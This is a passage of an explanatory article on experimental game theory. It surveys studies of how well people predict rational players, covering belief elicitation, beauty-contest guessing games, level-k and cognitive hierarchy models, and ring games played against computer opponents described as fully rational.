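# How well people forecast the choices of rational optimizers in simple games

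## What does it mean to forecast a rational optimizer?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Its standard player is the rational optimizer, who always picks the option with the highest expected payoff, which is the average value of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the player thinks each one is. Experimental economists have spent decades measuring how far ordinary people fall short of that standard. A related question is how well people can predict the choices of a player who meets it. Small games suit this question because a researcher can solve them on paper and compare the optimizer's choice with people's forecasts.

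A rational optimizer chooses whatever best serves its goals, given its beliefs. It need not be selfish or well informed, because its goals may include fairness and its beliefs may be wrong. Experimenters usually pay subjects money and treat money as the goal, a simplification that makes some results harder to interpret.

### The basic terms in one small game

In *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games* (Rey-Biel, 2005), eighty London students from fields other than economics played ten small games once each. In one game, the row player chooses Up, Middle or Down while the column player chooses Left, Centre or Right. Each cell below gives their earnings in pounds, with the row player's first.

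| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 3, 9 | 4, 8 | 5, 7 |
| Middle | 5, 7 | 7, 5 | 7, 5 |
| Down | 9, 3 | 9, 3 | 8, 4 |

The two amounts always add up to £12, so whatever one player gains the other loses; economists call such a game constant-sum. (Half the students saw £6 each in the Middle–Left cell, which leaves the best choices unchanged.)

A best response is the choice with the highest payoff for a player, given what the others do or what the player believes they will do. For the column player, Left is the best response to Up and to Middle, and Right is the best response to Down. For the row player, Down has a payoff of 9, 9 or 8, depending on the column, which is higher than any payoff from Up or Middle. Down is therefore a dominant option, meaning it is best whatever the other player does. Up and Middle are dominated, meaning some other option is always better.

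The column player has no dominant option and must predict what the row player will do. A rational row player will never choose Up or Middle. Striking out those two rows leaves only Down, against which Right earns £4 and either alternative earns £3. Iterated elimination is the procedure of striking out dominated options, then any that become dominated as a result, and so on. A choice's order of rationality is the number of rounds it survives. Down requires order 1, since the row player need only be rational. Right requires order 2, since the column player must be rational and also treat the row player as rational.

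A player can be more or less confident that an opponent is rational, and that level of confidence can change the player's best choice. Suppose the column player expects the row player to choose Down with probability *p* and Middle otherwise. Right then earns 4*p* + 5(1 − *p*) on average and Left earns 3*p* + 7(1 − *p*), so Right is better only if *p* exceeds two thirds. A column player who understands the game perfectly but is only 60% confident that the row player will choose Down should choose Left.

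Down and Right form a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which each is a best response to the others, so neither player gains by changing alone. An equilibrium can exist even when elimination rules out no options. In another of Rey-Biel's games, no option is dominated, but the row player has one that always pays £5 and the column player has one that always pays £7. When both choose these safe options, neither can earn more by switching alone.

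When players move in turn, the corresponding method is backward induction, which means finding the best last move and then working back to the start. If the column player in the game above goes first, the row player will answer any move with Down, so the column player is choosing between £3, £3 and £4, and takes Right. Rey-Biel ran a sequential version of the same ten tables. Pairs reached the equilibrium outcome 91.5% of the time, compared with about 62% when both players chose at once. In the sequential version, the second player didn't have to forecast anything, and the first player only had to predict that the second would pick the largest of three visible numbers.

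### Three forecasting tasks

How hard an optimizer is to forecast depends mostly on the company it keeps.

An optimizer with a dominant option is the easiest to forecast, because the forecaster needs to know only its payoffs. Rey-Biel asked his subjects how many of the ten people on the other side would take each option. In the game above, column players forecast on average that 82% of row players would choose Down, and 80% did. In a companion game where the column player had the dominant option, the forecast was 69% and the true share 90%. In both games, people put less weight on the equilibrium choice of the player who had to think one step further. In the first game, row players put only 35% on Right, which 72.5% of column players chose. In the companion game, the forecast was 50% and the true share 60%, so this forecast was closer than the one for the player with the dominant option.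 The subjects were forecasting fellow students, not optimizers, so 100% would have been wrong. But in the first game, an optimizer facing those same students would also have chosen Right, since 80% of them played Down and two thirds was enough to make Right the best choice.

A different task is to forecast an optimizer when the players' rationality is common knowledge, meaning that all are rational, all know that all are, all know that all know it, and so on. In the beauty contest, for example, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. The average cannot exceed 100, so nobody has reason to go above 66.7. If nobody does, nobody has reason to go above 44.4, then 29.6, and after *n* rounds of this reasoning the ceiling is 100 × (2/3)^*n*. The ceiling approaches 0, so the optimizer and everyone else pick 0.

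Now put the same optimizer in a large group of ordinary people. If it expects them to average about 33, it picks two thirds of that, about 22. Its own number shifts the average a little, which matters in small groups. With *n* players and an expected average of *m* among the others, the number that lands exactly on the target is 2(*n* − 1)*m*/(3*n* − 2), which for *m* = 33 comes to 21.9 in a group of a hundred and 18.9 in a group of three. (With only two players the lower number always wins, so 0 is a dominant option and the company stops mattering.)

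So an optimizer's choice can differ from the equilibrium. Both large groups play by the same rules and have the same equilibrium of 0, yet in the ordinary group an optimizer that picked 0 would lose to anyone who said 20. A forecaster who answers "0, because it is rational" has found the equilibrium but has not predicted what the optimizer will choose. Predicting an optimizer among ordinary people requires knowing what it believes about them, and a sound forecast of how they behave is only a substitute for that knowledge. An optimizer that expects an average of 45 will say 30, and it is still an optimizer even if the average turns out to be 33.

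### Three ways to measure a forecast

The most direct way to learn someone's forecast is to ask for it. Experimenters call the answer a stated belief, and they often pay subjects for accuracy. Schotter and Trevino (2013), in *Belief Elicitation in the Lab*, describe the most common payment scheme, the quadratic scoring rule, which goes back to a 1950 proposal for getting weather forecasters to report honestly. A subject who reports probability *r* earns 1 − (1 − *r*)² if the event happens and 1 − *r*² if it does not. If the subject's true belief is *p*, expected earnings peak where *p*(1 − *r*) = (1 − *p*)*r*, or *r* = *p*. Reporting honestly is therefore the best choice, at least for subjects who do not mind risk.

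Honest reporting pays best, but only by a small margin. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, studied a newer version of the method that rewards subjects with chances of winning a prize, so that honesty is optimal for cautious people too. They told subjects the true odds and asked them to report those odds. When the true odds were 80%, an honest report gave an 84% chance of the prize, and a report of 70% still gave 83%. Subjects who were shown these incentives misreported more often than subjects who were not, and their errors ran toward the middle of the scale. A stated belief can therefore be closer to the middle than the belief the person actually holds. Over all ten of Rey-Biel's games, subjects put an average of 58% on the equilibrium option, while 80% of choices went to it. Some of that gap may be real underestimation of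 other people and some may be cautious reporting, although 42% of the answers gave no weight to at least one option, which does not look cautious.

Asking people to state their beliefs can also change how they then play. Rutstrom and Wilcox, in *Stated beliefs versus inferred beliefs*, found this effect in a repeated game, but only in the early rounds and only for players with strongly asymmetric payoffs. Rey-Biel found no effect when he compared students who stated beliefs before choosing with students who chose first.

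A researcher can infer a player's forecast from their choice instead of asking for it. Someone who chooses 22 in the beauty contest presumably expected an average of 33. But Schotter and Trevino point out that a choice depends on both beliefs and preferences, and very different combinations of the two can produce the same choice. Chen, Fong and Lin (2024), in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, note that a choice also reveals only a lower bound on a player's reasoning ability, because a player able to reason many steps ahead will stop early when the opponents seem unlikely to follow.

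A player can even choose well without making a forecast. When Rey-Biel asked the first movers in his turn-taking games to explain their choices, 22.5% described a safety rule. One of them, a student of Russian history, "looked for the lowest number in each row" and took the row where that number was highest. In the table above, a column player who follows the same rule chooses Right without considering what the row player will do.

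Inferring people's forecasts from their choices also assumes that they act on those forecasts, and often they do not. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had subjects play fourteen games in which each player had three options, and state what they expected their opponents to do. In almost half the games, on average, subjects did not choose the best response to their own stated beliefs. Their beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than their actions did. The working-paper version suggests this is because people seemed to pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when predicting than when playing. On this evidence, a researcher who looked only at choices would underestimate what people can foresee when asked.

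Rey-Biel's subjects did better. In the 2005 version, 73% of choices were best responses to stated beliefs, compared with about a third expected from random choice. *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games* (Rey-Biel, 2009) reports 67.2% across a set that also included games without a constant sum. The students' choices were also closer to equilibrium than their beliefs were, the reverse of the pattern in Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker. Rey-Biel suggests the results may differ because his constant-sum games left less room for concern about fairness or the size of the pie, the payoffs were small whole numbers, and he asked "how many out of ten" instead of asking for a probability. The design changed all of these together, so we can't tell which mattered.

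Other experiments make it unlikely that the mismatch is just forgetfulness or kindness. In *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2019) had subjects rank the possible outcomes and state their beliefs, then kept both answers on the screen while the subjects chose. Only 54% of choices were best responses. The figure rose to 57% when choices were judged by each subject's own ranking of outcomes, which allows for goals other than money. Failures were rarer when they cost more, as one would expect if people choose with some noise.

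Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, attribute part of the inconsistency between people's beliefs and actions to noise in the beliefs themselves. They list seven earlier studies with consistency rates between 52% and 89%, the highest from games with two options per player, where random choice would already score 50%. In their own experiment, subjects had to choose one of four boxes, avoiding the one an earlier participant had picked. Subjects often changed their forecast when asked for it again seven seconds later with no new information. In Wolff and Folli's model, each person draws a new guess from a distribution of possible beliefs, once when choosing and once when reporting. If this model is right, some people have no single forecast to measure.

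The remaining measure is money lost, which is the difference between what a player earned and what the best response to the others' actual behavior would have earned. Unlike the other measures, it shows whether an error mattered, but it misses errors that happen to be harmless. The row players who gave Right a 35% chance were far off but lost nothing, because Down was their best choice regardless. For column players, the loss depends on the direction of the error. Four fifths of the row players chose Down and the rest chose Middle, so Right was worth £4.20 and Left £3.80. A column player who expected 100% Down was twenty percentage points too high but still chose Right, while one who expected 60% was twenty points too low, chose Left and lost 40 pence.

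Losses also reflect both poor forecasts and failures to act on good ones. Rey-Biel isolated the failures to act by measuring losses against each subject's own stated beliefs. These losses came to about 30 pence a game, compared with around £3 for the worst possible choices. Subjects whose forecasts were less accurate also tended to lose more by this measure (a correlation of 0.56).

### Three causes of a wrong forecast

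Suppose a column player in Rey-Biel's game chooses Left, and the row player, an optimizer, chooses Down. Choosing Left was a mistake, but at least three different failures could have caused it.

One explanation is limited reasoning: the column player never worked out that Down is best for the row player, or never looked at the row player's payoffs. Telling the column player that the opponent is flawless would not help, because the column player does not know what a flawless opponent would do.

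Another failure is doubt about the other player's reasoning. In this case, the column player saw that Down was dominant but was less than two thirds sure that the row player would see it. Such doubt is often reasonable against ordinary people. According to the thesis-chapter version of *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games*, 12 of the 80 students who had a dominant option did not choose it. Doubt is an error when the opponent is an optimizer, and it should shrink once the forecaster learns that. Chen and colleagues rely on this when they pair subjects with computer players and announce that the computers are fully rational. Both failures seem to be common. In an experiment by Jin (2021) that Chen and colleagues describe, about half of the players who reached order 2 or 3 were limited by ability, which leaves beliefs about others to explain many of the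 rest.

The last is a misjudgment of the other player's goals or beliefs. The column player may have assumed that the row player cared about an even split and would settle for Middle. In Rey-Biel's data that would have been a poor guess. All 12 students who passed over their dominant option chose the option that, in some sessions, offered an equal split, but seven of them were in sessions where no equal split was available. Misjudging beliefs causes errors in games like the beauty contest. A forecaster who is certain that a player is perfectly rational, and who carries the elimination all the way to 0, will still be 22 points off if that player expects the room to average 33 and so chooses 22.

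## How far ahead do people reason in number-guessing contests?

The beauty contest takes its name from John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared investors with entrants in a newspaper competition to pick the face closest to the average taste of all the entrants. When the aim is to match the average, someone who thinks one step ahead can give the same answer as someone who thinks ten steps ahead. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had players aim for a fraction of the average instead. Each further step of reasoning then leads to a lower number, so a player's number roughly indicates how many steps they took.

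### From 100 down to 0

In the general form of the contest, the target is the average guess multiplied by a fraction *p*, usually two thirds, which everyone knows in advance. The player whose guess is closest to the target wins a fixed prize, and players who tie share it.

When the target is two thirds of the average, iterated elimination lowers the highest remaining guess from 100 to 66.7, 44.4, 29.6 and 19.8, and to 1.7 after ten rounds. Each eliminated guess is only weakly dominated, meaning that some other guess always does at least as well and sometimes does better.

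A shorter argument, also in Nagel, shows that 0 is the only equilibrium. Suppose the highest number chosen is above 0. The target is a fraction of the average, so it lies below that number, and a player who chose the highest number would have a better chance of winning with a smaller one. Someone therefore has a reason to change their number unless everyone chooses 0.

The game can model realistic business decisions. *Iterated dominance and iterated best response in experimental "p-beauty contests"* (Ho, Camerer and Weigelt, 1998) describes developers choosing where to build resorts along a coast 1,000 miles long, with several natural attractions at the northern tip. An airport will be built at the average location of the resorts and attractions, and the developer nearest to it earns a bonus from tourists who don't want to travel further. The attractions shift the airport north of the average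 resort, just as multiplying by *p* puts the target below the average guess. With half as many attractions as resorts, *p* is exactly two thirds. Every developer wants to be somewhat north of the others, and the elimination argument puts all of them at the tip.

### First guesses and later rounds

Nagel ran the contest at the University of Bonn with groups of 15 to 18 people, who played four rounds for a prize of 20 marks (about $13) a round. After each round she wrote all the guesses, the average and the target on the blackboard. Some groups played with a *p* of two thirds and others with one half or four thirds.

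The average first-round guess was 36.7 when the target was two thirds of the average and 27.1 when it was one half. Nobody in either condition chose 0. Only 10% of guesses in the two-thirds groups were above 67, the crudest mistake. Taking 50 as a starting point, Nagel found that almost half of all guesses lay near 50*p* or 50*p*², which is 33 or 22 for two thirds and 25 or 12.5 for one half. Only 6 to 10% of players reasoned further ahead. Later contests gave much the same result. ChessBase's *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest* lists a target of 24.13 for a version that the economist Ariel Rubinstein ran over the internet, compared with 24.49 for Nagel's students.

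An optimizer who accurately predicted the Bonn students' guesses would have chosen about 25 in the two-thirds groups and about 13.5 in the one-half groups. In both conditions, at least a quarter of the players guessed close to that number.

Over the next three rounds, guesses fell quickly in the two-thirds and one-half groups. In the four two-thirds groups, the average guess was between 33 and 40 in the first round and between 3 and 17 in the fourth. In the one-half groups, more than half of the final guesses were below 1, although only 3 of the 48 players chose 0. When *p* was four thirds, guesses rose, and 68% of players chose 100 in the last round. These players had an easier task because 100 was the best response from the second round on, whereas the best response kept changing in the other groups.

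Nagel found no sign that this fall came from people learning to think further ahead. In every round, the most common guess was about two steps below the previous round's average, so players were reasoning about as far as they had at first, but from a lower number. A simpler rule described their adjustments better. Players who had cut too little from the previous average cut more the next time, and players who had cut too much cut less. About 73% of the changes by players who had just lost fitted this rule, which requires no forecast of what a rational opponent would do.

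Guesses fall toward equilibrium faster when one player has less influence on the target. Grosskopf and Nagel (2007), in *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior?*, compare several versions of the contest and report the fastest movement when the target depends on the median guess, which one wild guess hardly shifts. Movement was slowest when the target depended on the highest guess, and in the small groups that Ho and colleagues studied. Kocher and Sutter (2005), in *The decision maker matters*, found that teams that agree on a number together approached equilibrium faster than individuals. That is evidence about learning from results, which is a different skill from forecasting people one has never seen play.

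### Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models

The clusters near 33 and 22 suggested a model of how people arrive at their first guess. In the level-k model, a level-0 player chooses without strategy, for example at random, so that the average level-0 guess is 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and best-responds, a level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1, and so on. In symbols, *x*₀ = 50 and *x*ₖ = *p* × *x*ₖ₋₁, which gives *x*ₖ = 50 × *p*^*k*. With two thirds, levels 1 to 3 guess 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8. (The formula ignores the small effect of a player's own guess on the average, and Nagel saw no indication that anyone tried to allow for it.)

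A player's level differs from their order of rationality. A level-1 guess of 33.3 survives two rounds of elimination, so it looks like the choice of someone who is rational and treats the others as rational. But a level-1 player has only taken two thirds of 50, assuming no reasoning by the others. A level-2 guess of 22.2 survives three rounds, since the ceiling is 29.6 after three rounds and 19.8 after four. In this game, a level-*k* guess always survives *k* + 1 rounds, so scoring people by elimination can overstate how much they think about each other's reasoning.

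Level-k players also hold an odd belief, namely that everybody else is exactly one step behind them. The cognitive hierarchy model, which Camerer, Ho and Chong published in 2004, replaces it with a more plausible one. The model assumes that the share of players at level *k* follows a Poisson distribution, *f*(*k*) = *e*^(−τ) × τ^*k* / *k*!, where τ is the average number of steps in the population. Each player knows the relative sizes of all the levels below their own and believes that nobody has reached their own level or beyond. The guess is then

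*x*ₖ = *p* × [*f*(0)*x*₀ + … + *f*(*k*−1)*x*ₖ₋₁] / [*f*(0) + … + *f*(*k*−1)].

If τ is 2, the sizes of levels 0, 1 and 2 are in the ratio 1:2:2. A level-2 player expects an average of (50 + 2 × 33.3)/3, or 38.9, and guesses 25.9. A level-3 player expects an average of (50 + 2 × 33.3 + 2 × 25.9)/5, or 33.7, and guesses 22.5.

| | Level-k model | Cognitive hierarchy model (τ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 (average) | 50 | 50 |
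| Level 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Level 2 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| Level 3 | 14.8 | 22.5 |
| Unlimited steps | 0 | 19.9 |

The bottom row matters most for predicting an optimizer. In the level-k model, unlimited depth leads to a guess of 0, which loses in a room of ordinary people. In the cognitive hierarchy model, a player who thinks further has a more complete picture of the population, and the guess settles at two thirds of the true average, exactly what an optimizer with accurate beliefs would choose. Matching real groups requires little reasoning, since a τ of about 1.1 reproduces the average of 36.7 in Nagel's two-thirds groups.

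The level-k and cognitive hierarchy models both predict guesses in the standard contest roughly correctly, so telling them apart requires a different game. Hanaki, Sutan and Willinger (2016), in *The strategic environment effect in beauty contest games*, designed two contests with the same equilibrium of 60. The target was 20 plus two thirds of the others' average in one, and 100 minus two thirds of the others' average in the other. Under the level-k model, each level's guess is equally far from 60 in both contests. Level-1 players, for instance, choose 53.3 when the rule adds and 66.7 when it subtracts. Under the cognitive hierarchy model, level-2 players respond to a mixture of level-0 and level-1 players. When the rule subtracts, level 0 averages 50 and level 1 chooses 66.7, so their errors lie on opposite sides of 60 and largely cancel, and a level-2 player chooses 59.3. When the rule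 adds, both levels guess below 60, and a level-2 player chooses 54.8.

More than 1,000 people took part. In groups of five or more, guesses were further from 60 when the rule added than when it subtracted, as the cognitive hierarchy model implies. Smaller groups showed no such difference. Hanaki and colleagues had expected the effect to fade in small groups, because a player who faces only one or two others cannot rely on their errors averaging out.

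### Why a guess is weak evidence about reasoning

A guess of 22 could come from a level-2 player who can think no further, or from a game theorist who has reasoned all the way to 0 but expects the others to stop early. In *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, Agranov and colleagues (2012) break a player's observed level into three parts: what the player believes about level 0, what the player expects of the others' reasoning, and how many steps the player can take. They changed subjects' expectations about their opponents, and argue that the distribution of observed levels depends heavily on those expectations.

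The starting point of 50 is an assumption too. A guess of 22.2 is two steps down from 50 but three steps down from 75, so we can't tell from the guess alone where the player started. Nagel also considered a start at 100, where the elimination argument begins. If players started there, guesses in the two-thirds groups should bunch around 66.7, 44.4 and 29.6, and they don't. When *p* is four thirds, a start at 100 leaves every step at 100 and can't explain the other clusters. So 50 describes the group better than 100 does, though it may be wrong for any particular player.

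Estimates of how many people reason at each level depend on these assumptions. Ho and colleagues, for example, assumed in estimating the shares that all players think they are one step ahead of everyone else. Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues (1999) object in *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* that such estimates change a great deal depending on how players are assumed to view each other.

### Newspaper readers and game theorists

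Nagel and colleagues' own evidence comes from a much larger group. In 1997, the *Financial Times* in Britain, the business daily *Expansión* in Spain and the science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* in Germany invited their readers to play the two-thirds contest. About 7,900 people entered. They had a week or two to think, and the prizes ranged from about $600 to a pair of transatlantic flights. The average guesses were 18.9, 25.5 and 22.1 respectively, and the winning numbers were 13, 16.99 and 14.7. In all three contests, guesses clustered near 33, near 22 and at the equilibrium.

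To compare these readers with other groups, the researchers modelled each set of guesses as a mixture of four bell curves and a flat band of arbitrary guesses. They fixed one curve near the equilibrium and estimated the positions of the other three from the data. Among newspaper readers, those three curves centred on 33.5, 22.9 and 13.5, close to the level-k values. The share of guesses in each part of the mixture differed greatly from group to group.

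| | Players | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Near equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory students | 86 | 34% | 38% | 18% | 10% | 0% |
| Newspaper readers | 7,889 | 27% | 11% | 23% | 12% | 27% |
| Economists and game theory students | 146 | 11% | 17% | 10% | 8% | 55% |

Training in game theory clearly goes with lower guesses, but the effect of thinking time is less certain. Nagel and colleagues think more time has some effect, because about 7% of economics students in Barcelona who took the question home for a week chose the equilibrium, while none of the students in the Bonn laboratory did. However, by the same statistical method, 14% of the Barcelona students who answered in class were near the equilibrium.

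Many entrants explained their guesses, and the researchers drew 50 comments from *Spektrum* readers who had described the reasoning all the way to 0. Of these readers, 21 guessed between 0 and 1. The other 29 guessed higher because they expected others to fall short, so their guesses understate how far they could reason. Even so, the average guess of all 50 was 6, and 80% of them guessed below 10, while the winning number was 14.7. Most of these readers therefore understood the game fully but overestimated how far others would reason. Nagel and colleagues connect the lowest guesses with false consensus, the tendency to assume that other people reason the way you do.

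An eighth-grade mathematics class in Göttingen discussed the same difficulty. One pupil pointed out that nothing above 66.7 could win, another proposed multiplying by two thirds repeatedly, and the class saw that this could continue forever. They could not settle how many other readers would notice this. One girl thought that people who read such a magazine must be quite sophisticated, and the class submitted 0.0228623.

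Some entrants did better by collecting data. Twenty-one *Spektrum* readers said they had first run the contest themselves, among friends, relatives or school classes. Half of them guessed between 12 and 17, a range that included all three winning numbers, compared with 14% of all entrants. One reader recruited 150 players through an internet newsgroup. Their guesses gave a target of 14.81, and the reader submitted 14.2, narrowly missing the prize. A small sample of real guesses seems to have helped more than further rounds of deduction, although the readers who collected one were probably unusual in other ways.

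### Two players, and no forecast to make

If most people guess above 0 only because they doubt the other players, they should guess 0 in a game where the best guess doesn't depend on what others do. Grosskopf and Nagel created such a game by limiting it to two players.

When two players choose different numbers, the average is the point halfway between their guesses. The target is two thirds of the average, so it is nearer to the lower guess, which always wins. A player who chooses 0 therefore beats every positive number and ties with another 0. A positive guess never does better than this, and it loses to every guess below it, so 0 is weakly dominant. The same proof works for any *p* below 1. It fails with three players. If they choose 0, 20 and 60, the target is 17.8 and 20 wins.

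In the two-player contest, neither a rational player nor someone predicting an optimizer's choice needs a belief about how the opponent reasons. Yet *The two-person beauty contest* (Grosskopf and Nagel, 2008) reports that of 132 first-year students in Barcelona who were new to the game, only 13 chose 0, and 28 chose a number above 50. Their first guesses did not differ significantly from those of 36 students who began in large groups, where a guess above 0 makes sense. Economic researchers who played the game at conferences also guessed significantly above 0.

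The students then played ten rounds against the same opponent. In the last round, 25 of the 34 students who saw the opponent's number after each round chose 0. Only 12 of the 46 who were told just whether they had won did so, about the same proportion as among those who were told nothing (13 of 52). Even in the first group, the median guess took seven rounds to reach 0. Some players chose 0 because they were copying their opponent. One student wrote in the tenth round that the other player always won with 0 and that he wanted to see whether it would work for him.

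The students then moved into a large group, where those who had seen their opponent's numbers raised their guesses. Another 36 students played in the opposite order, and they also raised their guesses when they went from the large group to the two-player game. Doubt about others could give rational players a reason for the first increase, but nothing justifies the second. Grosskopf and Nagel conclude that people start higher whenever a new game begins, and that limited reasoning, more than doubt about others, explains most guesses above 0 in the large contest as well.

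The newspaper comments show that this can't be true of everyone, and there is a milder reading of the students' mistake. A player who expects the opponent to say 50 and tries to hit the target exactly should choose 25, because two thirds of the average of 25 and 50 is 25. But the player has missed that the prize goes to whoever is closer, so there is no need to hit the target.

*The control of game form recognition in experiments* (Chou, McConnell and colleagues, 2009) tested whether failures like this come from misunderstanding the rules. The researchers presented the two-player contest in several ways and found that many subjects had little grasp of how choices led to outcomes and payoffs. When they recast it as a simple game with the same structure in a familiar setting, subjects chose the weakly dominant option. So the 90% failure rate partly reflects how experimenters present the game,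 and it overstates how many people cannot recognize a dominant option. Still, someone who has misread the rules will probably mispredict an optimizer's choice as well as misjudge their own.

In the two-player contest, the opponent's choice is irrelevant, so players don't need to predict it. In games where it does matter, experimenters have removed doubt about the opponent by replacing human opponents with computer players that follow a known rule.

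## Do people forecast better when told the opponent is perfectly rational?

People forecast modestly better when told the opponent is perfectly rational. Chen and colleagues told students in Taiwan that their opponents were computer players that aim to earn as much as possible. In a set of guessing games, 30% of the students reasoned all the way to the solution, compared with 16% when the same students faced choices recorded from other people. The guesses that fell short of the solution were similar in both cases. Most students apparently could not work out what a rational player would do, even when told they were facing one.

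### A ring of four players

In a guessing game, researchers have to infer a player's whole chain of reasoning from a single number. *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (Kneeland, 2015) introduced the ring game, which splits the chain into separate choices. Four players each have three options. Each player's earnings depend on their own choice and the next player's, with player 1 following player 4.

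*Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?* (Jin, 2018) used the payoffs below. Each cell lists what an option pays if the next player in the ring chooses a, b or c.

| Option | Player 1 (depends on player 2) | Player 2 (depends on player 3) | Player 3 (depends on player 4) | Player 4 (depends on player 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 30, 6, 20 | 32, 24, 4 | 18, 20, 26 | 8, 12, 24 |
| b | 4, 20, 32 | 36, 20, 10 | 14, 8, 36 | 20, 16, 32 |
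| c | 12, 40, 6 | 26, 18, 16 | 6, 24, 28 | 18, 14, 20 |

Player 4's dominant option is b. Player 3 has no dominant option and must predict player 4's choice. If player 4 chooses b, player 3 can earn 20 from a, 8 from b or 24 from c, and so should choose c. Player 2 must predict this choice. If player 3 chooses c, player 2 can earn 4, 10 or 16 from the same options, and so should also choose c. If player 2 chooses c, player 1 can earn 20, 32 or 6, and so should choose b.

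Each link in the chain requires one more order of rationality, from order 1 (simply being rational) for player 4 to order 4 for player 1. Stopping a link too early can reduce a player's earnings. Of player 2's three options, b has the highest single payoff and the highest average, so a player 1 who looks at player 2's payoffs but not player 3's will expect b, choose c in the hope of 40, and earn 6.

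Subjects also play a second ring in which player 4's options have different labels and all other payoffs stay the same. Player 4's dominant option is now c, so player 3 should now choose b, and players 1 and 2 should now choose a. A subject who doesn't consider player 4's payoffs has no reason to answer the two rings differently. Picking at random gets both rings right from any given position one time in nine.

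Among Kneeland's subjects, who played against other people, 93% reached at least order 1, 71% at least order 2, 44% at least order 3, and 22% order 4. She classified them by assuming that people don't react to payoffs too far along the ring for them to think about. Chen and colleagues question that assumption, because Lim and Xiong found in 2016 that more than three quarters of their subjects changed their choices between two identical rings. With choices this noisy, any one person's measured order is approximate.

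### How the experiment described the computers

Chen and colleagues analyzed data from 293 students at National Taiwan University, after losing data from another six to computer crashes. The students played two ring games from all four positions and then three guessing games. They played the full set once against computers and once against recorded human choices. Of the 293, 136 

faced the computers first and the other 157 faced the human choices first. They had three minutes for each decision and learned no results until the end. In each ring game they started as player 1 and finished as player 4, so that the order of play would not reveal the steps of the solution.

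The instructions described the computers in three lines: the computers aim to earn as much as possible for themselves, each computer believes that every participant will try to do the same, and each computer believes that every participant believes the computers have this aim. Chen and colleagues adapted this wording from a bargaining experiment Johnson and colleagues published in 2002.

Each line adds one order of rationality, and a student playing as player 1 needs all three. The first line guarantees that computer 4 will take its dominant option. The second means that computer 3 will expect this, and the third means that computer 2 will expect computer 3 to expect it. The instructions did not reveal what the computers would choose. Some earlier experimenters had told subjects the computer's exact strategy or explained what an equilibrium is, but Chen and colleagues worried that this would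 teach people how to play.

In the guessing games, two players each chose a whole number from 1 to 100. Players earned less the further their number was from *p* times the other player's number, where *p* was one third, one half or two thirds. The best guess depends on the opponent's number, unlike in the two-player beauty contest, so players need to forecast that number. When *p* is one third, iterated elimination removes all numbers above 33, then those above 11, then those above 4, and finally all except 1.

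When *p* is two thirds, the same four rounds leave every number up to 20, so a student who took the three lines literally could defend any guess in that range, although the computer chose 1. Chen and colleagues gave such guesses full credit. But they assigned each student the lowest order shown in any of the three games, so a student had to choose 1 in the one-third game to reach order 4.

The recorded human choices came from students who had been playing against the computers, so those choices were probably more rational than the choices of people who expected ordinary opponents. This may have reduced the difference between the two conditions. Students also knew that their decisions could not affect anyone else's earnings, so they had no reason to depart from the best response out of fairness or generosity.

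### Who improved and who did not

As player 4, over 97% of students chose the dominant option in both rings, whether they faced computers or human choices.

In the positions that required a forecast, students were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the equilibrium option in both rings when they played against computers. For player 2, the share rose from 23% to 37%. The statistical evidence for an increase was strong for player 2 but weak for player 3, who only had to predict a computer with a dominant option. Against the computers, 74 of the 293 students (25%) chose the equilibrium option in every position of both rings.

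In the guessing games, 13 to 16 percentage points more students chose 1 against the computers than against people, depending on *p*. Chen and colleagues could not detect any difference between the distributions of the remaining guesses. If the description of the computers had helped everyone think one step further, guesses would have fallen across the whole range. The pattern fits better with a minority who had already worked out the full solution, but who guessed higher against people because they doubted that the other player had worked it out too.

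Even against the computers, 38% of students were at order 1 in the guessing games, and only 6% were at order 3. When Chen and colleagues took the lower of each student's results in the ring and guessing games, about 70% of students were below order 3. Of the 293 students, 249 did at least as well against the computers as against human choices, and 44 did worse.

Students' results in one kind of game predicted their results in the other fairly well, but only when they played against computers. In that case, 38% of students showed the same order in both kinds of game, about 6 percentage points more than if the results had been unrelated. Among students who solved every position in the ring games, 66% also chose 1 in all three guessing games when playing against computers, compared with 38% when playing against human choices.

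The middle orders were much less stable. Most students at order 2 in the ring games dropped to order 1 in the guessing games, and nobody was at order 3 in both. Chen and colleagues therefore tried a simpler classification with three types: people who choose at random, people who merely avoid dominated options, and people who play the equilibrium. It predicted guesses from ring choices with 30 to 60% less error than the orders of rationality did. Perhaps some students at orders 2 and 3 were not reasoning about other players' reasoning.

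The small payments may also have reduced students' effort. Against a computer that chose 1 in the one-third game, a guess of 33 earned 13.5 units and a guess of 1 earned 19.9. The difference was worth about 87 US cents, and students lost it only if the experimenters drew that round for payment. But low effort is unlikely to fully explain the results, because students did better on every order-based measure if they had scored well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions that each invite a quick wrong answer, or had planned correctly in a separate task that required looking ahead to their own later choice.

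Some apparent failures against human choices were good forecasts. In the first ring, enough of the recorded players had departed from the equilibrium that players 1 and 2 could earn more by departing from it too. In the second ring, the equilibrium option was still best. Against the recorded human choices, a quarter of students chose the best option in both rings as player 1, and 27% did as player 2. Against the computers, 18% and 19% chose the same combination. Iterated elimination assigns these students a low order, even though they chose what an optimizer with accurate beliefs about the human players would have chosen.

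### Cautious choices

Some students who could not predict their opponent seem to have protected themselves against bad outcomes. In Chen and colleagues' rings, players 1, 2 and 3 each had a secure option, the one with the highest minimum payoff. In the first ring, this was never the equilibrium option, which could pay these players nothing if the next player did something unexpected.

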